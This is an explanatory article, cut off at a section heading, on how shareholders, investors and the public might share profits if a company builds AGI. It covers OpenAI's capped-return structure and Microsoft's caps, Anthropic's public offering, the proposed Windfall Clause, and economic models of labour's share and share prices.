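# Equity returns and profit-sharing if a company builds artificial general intelligence, and how the terms can be fixed in advance

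## Shares, profits and the reasons to settle terms before AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. A company that built it might earn more than any firm in history, and under ordinary company law the gains would go to its shareholders. Since 2019, researchers, politicians and some AI companies have proposed ways to change that in advance. Some proposals would limit what an investor may receive. Others would have companies pledge part of any enormous profit to charity, or would place shares with a nonprofit or a public investment fund. The main real example is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In 2019 it adopted a cap on investors' returns and an "AGI clause", a set of terms in its agreements with Microsoft that would change the two companies' rights if AGI was declared. It had dropped both by April 2026.

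### What a shareholder owns

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and equity is the general term for such ownership. Shareholders can make money from dividends, which are payments out of the company's earnings, or by selling their shares for more than they paid. Holders of common stock, the usual kind, can vote at shareholder meetings. Preferred stock usually carries no vote, but its holders receive dividends first and rank ahead of common stockholders if the company goes bankrupt, according to *Stocks*, a US government guide for investors. Common stockholders also rank behind creditors, and they receive a dividend only if the board decides to pay one, according to an EBSCO reference article.

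Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus of the company that develops Claude, has a section headed "There Will Be No Dividends". Holders of such shares receive money only when they sell them, and the buyers are paying for what later holders may collect.

A company can also separate voting rights from rights to its profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company of the founders, that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters but no claim on profits. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, have the same financial rights as ordinary shares but almost no vote. A company can therefore promise away a large part of its profits without giving up control, or give up control without promising away its profits.

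Revenue is what customers pay a company, while profit is what remains after costs. The difference matters a great deal for AI developers because their computing costs are huge, and "profit" has several meanings. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion and an operating loss (a loss on its ordinary business) of $1.26 billion. Its net loss was about $104 billion, most of which SmartAsset attributes to noncash changes in the value of certain financing instruments. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, calls it unprofitable under standard accounting rules. A partner with a revenue share, a fixed percentage of sales, would have collected money throughout, while a charity with a claim on net profit would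 have received nothing.

When a company raises money by issuing new shares, it dilutes existing shareholders, whose fraction of the company can shrink even if they sell nothing. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's March 2026 funding round: investors committed $122 billion to a company valued at $730 billion beforehand, for a total of $852 billion. If every share has the same price, the new investors own 122/852 of the company, or about 14.3 percent. Someone who held 10 percent before and bought nothing now holds 10 × 730/852, or about 8.6 percent. The stake is still worth $73 billion, because the company now has the new cash, but it brings a smaller share of any later profits or growth in value. Some shareholders have pre-emptive rights, which let them buy enough of each new issue to keep their percentage. Using these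 rights takes money, and a charity whose wealth consists of its shares may have little to spend.

### Nonprofit parents and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit has no shareholders and must spend what it earns on its stated purpose, but it can own and control a business, as the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation does. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the Group's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

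OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose. Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, created the form in 2013. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only so far as this serves the stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026). Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. In July 2026 a Delaware court applied this rule to a deal that changed control of a company. Directors of ordinary companies may have to get the best price for stockholders in such a deal,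 but directors of a public benefit corporation need not maximise stockholder value, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026).

The public benefit corporation form lets directors share profits but sets no amount. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so nobody can sue for the portion due to "humanity", the beneficiary in both companies' mission statements. Since 2020, a company has also been able to drop the status without a supermajority vote of its stockholders. Anyone who wants a definite share of AGI profits to go to the public needs a more specific term.

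### Why AGI strains the usual arrangement

Most people live mainly on wages, and only a minority own much capital. In the United States, the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). AGI could push it much lower because AI can act as both capital and labour. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that when equipment does the work, its owners may collect income that workers used to earn.

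Whether this happens depends on how easily AI replaces people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour. If σ is 2, employers raise the ratio of AI to labour by 2 percent, so spending on AI rises by about 1 percent relative to spending on labour. If σ is 0.5, they raise the ratio by only half a percent, so relative spending on AI falls. The dividing line is σ = 1, and *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves that, in its model of the whole economy, more AI lowers the labour share if and only if σ is above 1.

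Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the same paper's numerical example, a 10 percent increase in the stock of AI raises wages by about 0.35 percent and output by about 1.38 percent, while the labour share falls by about 1 percent. *Resolving the automation paradox* likewise estimates that further automation would raise average wages, but expects inequality to grow because so few people own most of the capital. Both results describe economies in which people still do much of the work, and the worry about AGI is that they might not. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) treats mass joblessness as a possibility worth insuring against, without calling it probable.

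Even if income does move to owners, it might spread across thousands of companies. The argument that a few AI developers would take most of it begins with the costs of training. A leading model requires advanced chips, electricity and scarce specialists, which favours companies that already have them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that the same groups often own several stages of production, from chips and cloud computing to finished products. In *The Windfall Clause*, a longer report on a proposed pledge to donate extreme profits, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) add a reason specific to general systems. If what a model learns in one field helps it in the next, a company active in many fields gains an advantage over specialists. But they also note that if skills transfer poorly, the result could be a separate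 monopoly in each industry, with no global winner.

So far, many organisations compete to produce leading AI models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, puts their concentration in 2025 at around 490 on an index where a monopoly would score 10,000. Cloud computing is more concentrated, with three companies holding 63 percent of the market. These figures measure models and market shares, not profits. They are also weak evidence about what would happen if only one company had AGI.

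Another doubt, raised by Peterson, is that the developer of a valuable technology may earn little from it if other companies own what is needed to bring it to market, such as factories or distribution networks. If a model helps to discover a drug, the model's developer might earn only a usage fee, while the pharmaceutical company keeps the rest of the income from the drug. Investors have nonetheless paid prices that only very large earnings would justify. Peterson calculates that to support the valuations in their spring 2026 funding rounds, OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined annual revenue of $2.79 trillion after ten years under one set of assumptions and $733 billion under a more generous one.

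### The case for settling terms early

While nobody knows which company or country will win the race to AGI, each has a reason to insure itself against losing. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, works through an example with the United States and China and extends the reasoning to companies. Each side has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and otherwise keeps 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each. If each side values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase counts the same, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because ½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100. Both sides should therefore much prefer the deal. The benefit shrinks for a side as it pulls ahead, and once its chance of winning passes roughly 92 percent, it would rather gamble than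 accept an even split. Once a side has won, it no longer has a loss to insure against.

This works because both sides dislike risk. A party that cared only about its average result would be almost indifferent between a certain 5,000 and an even chance of 10,000. Many shareholders are closer to that position than a state is, particularly those who hold stock in several AI companies and so own part of the winner anyway. For companies, the better argument is probably that promising early is cheaper. A promise that takes effect only at profits no firm has ever earned costs little while such profits look unlikely, but becomes expensive once a company expects them. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues conclude that time is running out.

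They also expect a company with AGI profits to be able to resist later demands by lobbying against new taxes, outspending opponents in court or finding loopholes. An early contract gives somebody a legal claim before the company has that power, but the claim must hold up against the company afterwards, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues concede that it might not. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* adds that early terms are likely to be fairer, because people who bargain before they know their own position tend to agree on terms that suit everyone, whereas terms set later reflect bargaining power.

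Companies may still be able to agree on terms late in the race, so "early or never" is too strong. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models companies that race to build powerful AI and can agree to share the winnings. When every company's capabilities are public knowledge, the range of agreements that all of them would rationally join is often wider late in the race than early on. In that model, more information often makes companies more willing to sign, the opposite of the insurance example.

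### The case against

Terms written years ahead may fit badly. A definition of AGI that seemed clear to its drafters may turn out to include a system that changes little or exclude one that changes a great deal. A profit that looks like a windfall today might be modest in a much larger economy. Two measures of "profit" can also differ widely within a single company and year, as Anthropic's 2026 accounts show. Forethought worries most that people will bind themselves to enormous commitments before they understand them. It suggests limiting how much anyone may stake and providing a way to void clearly misconceived deals. Allowing deals to be voided weakens the promise, because the party that comes to regret a deal is the one most likely to call it misconceived.

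The other difficulty is that investors choosing between two similar companies will prefer the one that has not promised its profits to somebody else. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues accept this as a valid concern. AI developers can hardly ignore this preference, because they need so much capital. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has signed deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. When OpenAI replaced its capped returns with conventional stock in 2025, it said the new structure would let it raise capital and attract staff. A company that needs new money every year has to renegotiate its terms with investors who never agreed to the original ones.

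### The parts of a sharing term

Every term of this kind needs a trigger, a formula, a recipient and a means of enforcement. Some American local governments already use such terms on a small scale when they subsidise a sports arena. If the owner later sells the team at a large gain, the public receives part of that gain. The sale is the trigger, the agreed portion is the formula, and the recipient is the local government, which can enforce the contract in court.

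Each part is harder for an AI company. Suppose a developer promises a charity 10 percent of annual profit above $100 billion. In a year with $150 billion of profit, it owes $5 billion. But somebody has to measure the profit, and the company may be able to shift it to a subsidiary or a later year. If the company doesn't pay, the charity must be able to afford a lawsuit against one of the richest companies in the world and be willing to bring it. The terms must also prevent the company from changing the promise on its own.

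The main instruments differ most visibly in what triggers them. OpenAI's return cap depended on how much each investor had already received, and its AGI clause depended on a finding about the technology. The Windfall Clause, a pledge that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, would depend on a company's profits relative to gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy.

### Main events, 2019 to December 2026

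- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns and agrees the AGI clause with Microsoft.
- 2020: O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues publish the full Windfall Clause proposal.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces its new structure, with conventional stock in place of capped returns.
- April 2026: OpenAI and Microsoft amend their agreement; OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030 up to a total limit.
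- April 2026: OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund, as Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США*, recounts.
- June 2026: US Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50 percent tax on AI companies' stock, with the shares going to a public fund.
- July 2026: News reports describe talks on giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.
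- 18 November 2026: Anthropic (2026) prices its first public share offering at $83 a share.
- 4 December 2026: EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports the value of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

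## What ordinary shareholders would receive after AGI

Ordinary shares carry no special term for AGI. If a company's value rises a hundredfold, the value of a shareholder's claim rises with it, unless the company has promised part of the gain to somebody else. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, Microsoft, venture capital firms, employees and the Foundation all hold ordinary equity that grows in proportion to the company's value, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. But the Foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to obtain shares later. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes OpenAI's statement that the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Those extra shares would reduce the other shareholders'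 fraction of the company, so they would give up part of a very large gain.

A proportional claim on a company's value doesn't entitle shareholders to cash, because the board decides whether to pay dividends. Ordinary shareholders may have little say over who is on the board. At Anthropic, a trust can elect most of the directors through a class of shares with no claim on profits, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. At SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, Elon Musk elects most of the board as long as he holds a majority of the votes in one class of shares, according to the company's amended prospectus (*S-1/A*). Shareholders in such companies could wait years for a dividend after AGI.

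### A worked example

Suppose an investor pays $852 million for 0.1 percent of a company valued at $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation in March 2026. The company then issues enough new shares to reduce each existing shareholder's fraction of the company by 40 percent, and its value reaches $20 trillion. The investor now owns 0.06 percent, worth $12 billion, or about 14 times the purchase price. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

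| Change to the example | Value of the stake | Multiple of the price paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $12 billion | 14.1 |
| No dilution | $20 billion | 23.5 |
| 70 percent dilution | $6 billion | 7.0 |
| Company reaches only $5 trillion | $3 billion | 3.5 |
| Company reaches $30.9 trillion | $18.5 billion | 21.8 |
| Investor buys at a valuation of $1.25 trillion | $12 billion | 9.6 |
| A government takes half of every stake | $6 billion | 7.0 |
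| One chance in ten of $20 trillion, otherwise nothing | $1.2 billion on average | 1.4 |

The journalist Garrison Lovely calculated the $30.9 trillion from the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the worth of AGI and OpenAI's share of it. Mowshowitz quotes the figure and calls the calculation "deeply silly", but still expects most of OpenAI's possible profits to lie in futures where it earns more than $1 trillion. The $1.25 trillion is the valuation at which OpenAI raised $11 billion in November 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

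The chance of success matters more than anything else in the table. If failure leaves the shares worthless, the investor needs a 7.1 percent chance of the $20 trillion outcome to break even on average. The annual return also depends on timing, since a 14-fold gain is about 30 percent a year over ten years but only 14 percent a year over twenty.

Dilution depends on the price at which a company sells new shares. New investors received 14.3 percent of OpenAI in its March 2026 funding round, and three more rounds on those terms would dilute earlier holders by 37 percent. The $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November diluted existing holders by less than 1 percent. A 14-fold rise in OpenAI's share price could also trigger the Foundation's warrant, which would dilute the other holders further. The rows on dilution are somewhat artificial, because the company spends the new money on computing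 and might never reach $20 trillion without it.

Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, against $131 billion of cash on hand, and expects it to need more. Revenue may cover much of the difference. But if a company worth $852 billion had to raise $800 billion by selling new shares, the buyers would own 48 percent of it afterward. If the company were worth $5 trillion before the sale, they would own 14 percent.

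### Customers and suppliers

A company can build something very valuable and keep little of that value. Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for a job that an AI system can do with $10 of computing. A sole seller can charge almost $100 and keep nearly $90. If a rival offers an equally good system, the two sellers have reason to undercut each other until the price approaches $10, which leaves the customer with nearly $90 of the gain. If chips or electricity are scarce, their suppliers can raise the computing cost to, say, $60 and take $50 of the gain.

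In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use oases to illustrate a similar effect. A few people own all the water in a desert and earn high incomes from it. Any one of them can earn more by digging another well. If they all dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls, and the gains go to everyone who drinks the water.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also expects competition. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes him arguing that the company's return cap should end because it suited a world with one dominant AGI developer, not one with many great AGI companies. If he is right, shareholders in each company should expect only part of the profits from AGI. Competing companies can still earn good profits if their products differ or customers find it hard to switch, and a company even a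 few months ahead may be able to charge high prices during that time.

### Capital's share of income

Competition among AI companies determines how owners divide their income, but economists also ask how much income would go to owners as a group. Today, extra machines become less useful when there are too few people to operate them, so owners earn less on each machine while wages rise. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. Under full automation, AI and robots could do all the work people do, so extra machines would remain useful without extra people. Trammell and Patel conclude that capital's share would then approach 100 percent.

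Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If nearly all income came from wealth, and every kind of wealth became equally productive, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go higher. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Shares would gain much more, but their ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9, and 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022. If the rich also kept saving more and earning better returns than other people, the gap would keep widening.

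This is good news for shareholders in general. Trammell and Patel take no position on which companies would gain, though they expect young private companies to do best, and most people cannot buy shares in those. Private companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, nearly a year after the essay appeared. Small investors could then buy shares in one leading developer, but only after much of its growth had happened.

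The main economic objection concerns how easily machines replace people. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1, the level above which more capital raises capital's share. Trammell and Patel accept those estimates, and cite a review of 2,419 of them from 77 studies, but argue that full automation would end the pattern. Data from economies that needed workers can neither refute nor support that claim. The dispute is about whether people will remain necessary for something important. If they do, Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share could even increase, because people would spend a growing share of their income on whatever only humans can supply.

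The technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to find such work, as they did when machines replaced most farm labour, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also doubts that AI could take over the whole economy while property law stayed as it is. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often depend on unstated assumptions. The assumption about property law is probably the most important one for a shareholder, because a share is only a legal claim that somebody has to enforce.

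### Share prices and interest rates

Many shareholders will sell long before a company pays out AGI profits, so their return depends on what other investors will pay. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, argues in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) that people may buy AI shares partly as insurance against AI. Chen's model includes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share, so that household consumes 25 percent less than before.

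Dividends on AI shares rise to 3.2 times their former level when this happens, while dividends on other shares rise only to 1.2 times. The household is also poorer then, and under Chen's assumption about its dislike of risk, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it as before. AI shares pay most when money is most useful to the household, so investors will pay extra for them in advance. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 percent, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares at 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the ratios are 10.4 and 9.8.

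Anyone who buys at such a high price earns a lower return, because the price already includes part of the AGI gain. The insurance is also incomplete, because the household cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that do not yet exist. If a fifth of singularities end in human extinction, the price of AI shares falls to 20.5 times dividends, since dividends are worthless after extinction.

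Faster growth can instead lower share prices. Trammell and Patel, citing work by Chow and colleagues, note that prices might fall even while dividends rise, and Chen's formula gives the same result in a simple case. With no chance of a singularity, shares trade at 9.5 times dividends if growth is 2 percent a year, but at 5.8 times if growth is 4 percent, although every future dividend is larger. People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so they demand a higher return on their savings. On these assumptions, the interest rate rises from about 13 to 22 percent. Both rates are much too high to be realistic, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

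The two results differ because typical investors become poorer in Chen's singularity but richer in the simple growth case. Investors who expect to become poorer value AI shares as protection, while those who expect to become richer will pay less for any future payment. Forecasting share prices after AGI therefore requires forecasting who gains from it.

AI agents wrote nearly all of Chen's paper from a specification by Chen. Chen warns in the preface that one later result, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as stated because of a flaw in that specification. The price calculations do not depend on that result, but they assume that AI companies' dividends jump after a singularity, which competition or costly chips could prevent. As evidence, Chen notes that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 percent more than the broader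 S&P 500 since 2015. But higher profits could explain part of that difference, and both indexes contain AI companies.

### Taxes, seizure and safety orders

Governments could take part of the gains before or after they reach shareholders. Trammell and Patel think a steep worldwide tax on capital, or on income from it, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. Some politicians want companies to pay such taxes in shares, which would reduce each existing shareholder's fraction of the company.

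A heavy tax might still leave the owners of AI far richer than before. Chen considers a singularity in which total consumption grows tenfold while the typical household's share falls to a twentieth of its old level. Without help, the household consumes half as much as before. A 30 percent tax on the owners of AI, with 27 percent of the revenue lost to waste, would raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its old level. By the same equations, the owners would still consume more than 22 times what they did before. This result depends on explosive growth. If AGI raised output by only 50 percent, the owners would have much less to spare and would presumably fight the tax harder.

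Seizure could also leave shareholders with nothing. A government might nationalise an AGI developer for military reasons, or another country might steal the technology. Compensation would then depend on courts and politics, and the company's value just before the seizure might be hard to establish.

OpenAI's shareholders have also accepted a limit that could keep a valuable product off the market. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which accompanied the company's change of structure, requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and according to Mowshowitz it needs no formal justification. If OpenAI built AGI and the committee judged it unsafe, the company might be unable to sell its most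 valuable product.

### OpenAI's warning about money after AGI

A shareholder could also receive the full amount and find that it buys less than expected. OpenAI warned investors about this in the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the company in which they invested before the 2025 restructuring. The agreement advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI also displayed the warning on its website, as heise online's *Investments are donations* describes.

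OpenAI did not explain how money might lose its role, but there are several possibilities. If machines made most goods almost free, a large fortune would add little to its owner's comfort. Governments might ration things that remained scarce, such as land or computing power. After a catastrophe, there might be no working market. If scarce things were still sold, their prices would probably rise with everyone's wealth. In the worked example, the investor's stake grows 14-fold, but if the world's total wealth grew tenfold over the same period, the investor's share of it would rise by only about 40 percent. That share is a better guide than the growth of the stake to how much land the investor could buy.

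The warning had little legal force of its own. Investors kept their contractual claims to capped returns, so their investments were not donations. Its main effect was probably to make it harder for a disappointed investor to claim that OpenAI had misled them. Risk warnings in a stock-market prospectus have the same effect. US securities law requires these warnings, which both inform investors and protect the company from later lawsuits (Wang, 2026).

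Other, more consequential sentences in the agreement put OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and let the company reinvest all its cash without owing anything to its investors. An investor could not have sued for a payout merely because OpenAI had become rich.

These terms came from a contract, so they did not automatically pass to a new kind of company. In a public letter about OpenAI's restructuring plans, Not For Private Gain warned that directors of a public benefit corporation would have to put the mission first only if the new company's founding documents required it. The agreement with California kept that priority for safety and security. On other questions, OpenAI's directors now have only the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation.

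### AGI in stock-market filings

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their business and its risks in a prospectus. In its prospectus, filed in October 2026, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Mowshowitz finds the discussion of existential risk brief and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to look like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

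Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, a shareholder is betting on something close to AGI, whether or not the filing uses the term. Anthropic's legal purpose refers to "advanced AI" and sets no threshold at which shareholders' rights would change.

In its May 2026 filing, SpaceX estimated the potential market for AI at $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent of the market for all its businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). That figure covers possible sales by every supplier, before costs, so it cannot be compared with the $20 trillion company value in the worked example. A month earlier, Wang had reported SpaceX's warning, in a draft prospectus, that its planned AI data centres in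 space relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable.

Neither kind of statement is a neutral forecast, because a company has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of and a commercial reason to describe the largest possible market. OpenAI's warnings to public investors are not yet available because the prospectus it filed in June 2026 is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI has since moved its planned listing to the first half of 2027.

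## Caps on investors' returns

A return cap limits the total an investor may receive, however much the company earns. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations, and in March 2019 it created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit.

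### The 2019 structure

OpenAI turned to investors because its research was becoming too expensive for donors. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), three of its founders had estimated that developing AGI would cost $10 billion. Donors had pledged $1 billion when OpenAI started, but *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that the nonprofit received only a fraction of it.

Investors in the first round could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's part of the profits would otherwise have come to $5 billion, the other $4 billion went to the nonprofit. As a formula, an investor who puts in *I* under a cap of *m* times, and who would receive *P* without any cap, gets

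payout = the smaller of *P* and *m* × *I*

and the nonprofit gets whatever is left of *P*. The cap promised nothing. If the investor's part of the profits came to $30 million, the investor received $30 million, and if OpenAI never made a profit, the investor lost everything.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and decided when to pay investors. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI also warned that it might merge with another organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race to build AGI, even if this left its investors with little or nothing.

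The plan assumed that AGI would be extraordinarily profitable. OpenAI expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. A few months later, it said that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, according to Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. If OpenAI became merely a very successful software company, investors might take nearly all the profit, leaving almost nothing for the nonprofit.

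OpenAI's announcement described the mission as a permanent commitment but did not promise to keep the structure forever, saying that the company "may update our implementation as the world changes".

### Different caps for different investors

The multiple of 100 applied only to the first round. Each later investor negotiated a separate cap, and OpenAI expected the multiples to fall as it made progress and investing in it became less risky. If failure leaves an investor with nothing, the investor needs at least a 1/*m* chance of reaching a cap of *m* times to break even on average. That chance is 1 percent for a cap of 100 times and about 17 percent for a cap of six times.

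In 2021, Altman said the cap was "single digits now". He apparently meant the cap on new investments, since the first investors had already agreed their terms.

Microsoft, which became by far the largest investor, was not part of the first round, and Kahn reported in 2019 that OpenAI would not disclose its cap. The figures came out years later through Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial digest of the court record, lists a separate limit for each of Microsoft's three main investments:

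- $1 billion in July 2019, with a limit of $20 billion (20 times)
- $2 billion in March 2021, with a limit of $12 billion (6 times)
- $10 billion in January 2023, with a limit of $60 billion (6 times)

The multiple of six in 2021 fits Altman's remark. The three limits add up to $92 billion, a figure that also appears in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target, and The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* calls it a projection. Because the figure equals the sum of the limits, it was more likely the most that Microsoft could receive under its contracts than a forecast.

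### The order of payment

A cap fixes the most an investor can receive, but not how quickly the money arrives or who gets paid first. In January 2023, Kahn described the order of payment at OpenAI, based on documents Fortune had seen. The first investors would recover their original investment. Microsoft would then take 75 percent of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and after that 49 percent until it reached $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also take 49 percent, until they had received about $150 billion. As each group reached its limit, its share of the profits would pass to the nonprofit.

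The table follows this order. It assumes that the $92 billion includes Microsoft's original $13 billion, that other investors and employees receive the quarter of profits that Microsoft doesn't take at first, and that the nonprofit receives the remaining 2 percent once the two groups take 49 percent each. It leaves out the first investors' original money, which was comparatively small.

| Stage | Profit paid out | To Microsoft | To other investors and employees | To the nonprofit |
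| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Until Microsoft recovers $13 billion | $17 billion | $13 billion | $4 billion | $0 |
| Until Microsoft reaches $92 billion | $161 billion | $79 billion | $79 billion | $3 billion |
| Until the others reach $150 billion | $136 billion | $0 | $67 billion | $69 billion |
| Total | $315 billion | $92 billion | $150 billion | $73 billion |

The nonprofit would receive less than 2 percent of the first $179 billion of profit and all profit beyond about $315 billion. OpenAI was far from either figure. For 2022 it projected revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million, according to Kahn.

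The evidence for these terms varies in quality. OpenAI published the first-round multiple and the nonprofit's right to the excess, and it told a court in April 2025 that the capped structure was still in place. The $92 billion comes from Microsoft documents that Musk's lawyers showed to a jury. The 75 and 49 percent shares and the $150 billion limit come from Kahn's report, and OpenAI has not published the contracts behind them. Ithildin gives a total limit for all investors "north of $250 billion", which is close to the $242 billion in the table. But Ithildin says investors take all returns until they reach that total, while Kahn says the nonprofit starts to receive large sums as soon as Microsoft has received its $92 billion.

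### Caps that grew by 20 percent a year

In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that OpenAI's cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. Evidence from the Musk trial supports this. According to The Next Web, a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to the company's board in January 2023 included the same increase.

Accounts differ on which caps would grow. The Economist applies the increase to the original cap of 100 times the investment. The Next Web applies it to Microsoft's total cap of $92 billion, and Ithildin only to the $60 billion cap on the 2023 investment. Ithildin's version is the most specific, and an increase written into the newest contract would not necessarily have changed the older ones.

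A cap that starts at *C* and rises 20% a year is *C* × 1.2ⁿ after *n* increases. It doubles in 3.8 years and grows about sixfold in ten years and 38-fold in twenty. Microsoft's $60 billion limit would reach $372 billion after ten increases and $2.3 trillion after twenty. If the rule also covered the first investors, their limit would rise from 100 times their investment to more than 3,800 times in twenty years, and a $10 million investment could return $38 billion.

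Investors understandably asked for this, because a fixed multiple becomes a worse deal the longer they wait. Six times the original sum is a return of 43 percent a year if it is paid after five years, 20 percent after ten and 9 percent after twenty. A cap that grows by 20 percent a year allows investors an annual return of at least 20 percent however long OpenAI takes to become profitable.

Under this rule, the longer OpenAI took to pay Microsoft, the more Microsoft could collect before its share of the profits passed to the nonprofit. If the increases applied to whatever Microsoft had not yet received, and OpenAI paid out nothing for ten years, Microsoft's limit on the 2023 investment would be $372 billion and growing by $74 billion a year. With Microsoft taking a 49 percent share, OpenAI would need to distribute about $152 billion a year just to keep the unpaid amount from growing. If distributions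 stayed too low to do that, Microsoft would never reach its cap, and the nonprofit would never receive Microsoft's share. The contracts may have handled unpaid amounts differently, but any cap that grows faster than the company's profits will eventually stop limiting the investor's return.

### Too high or too low

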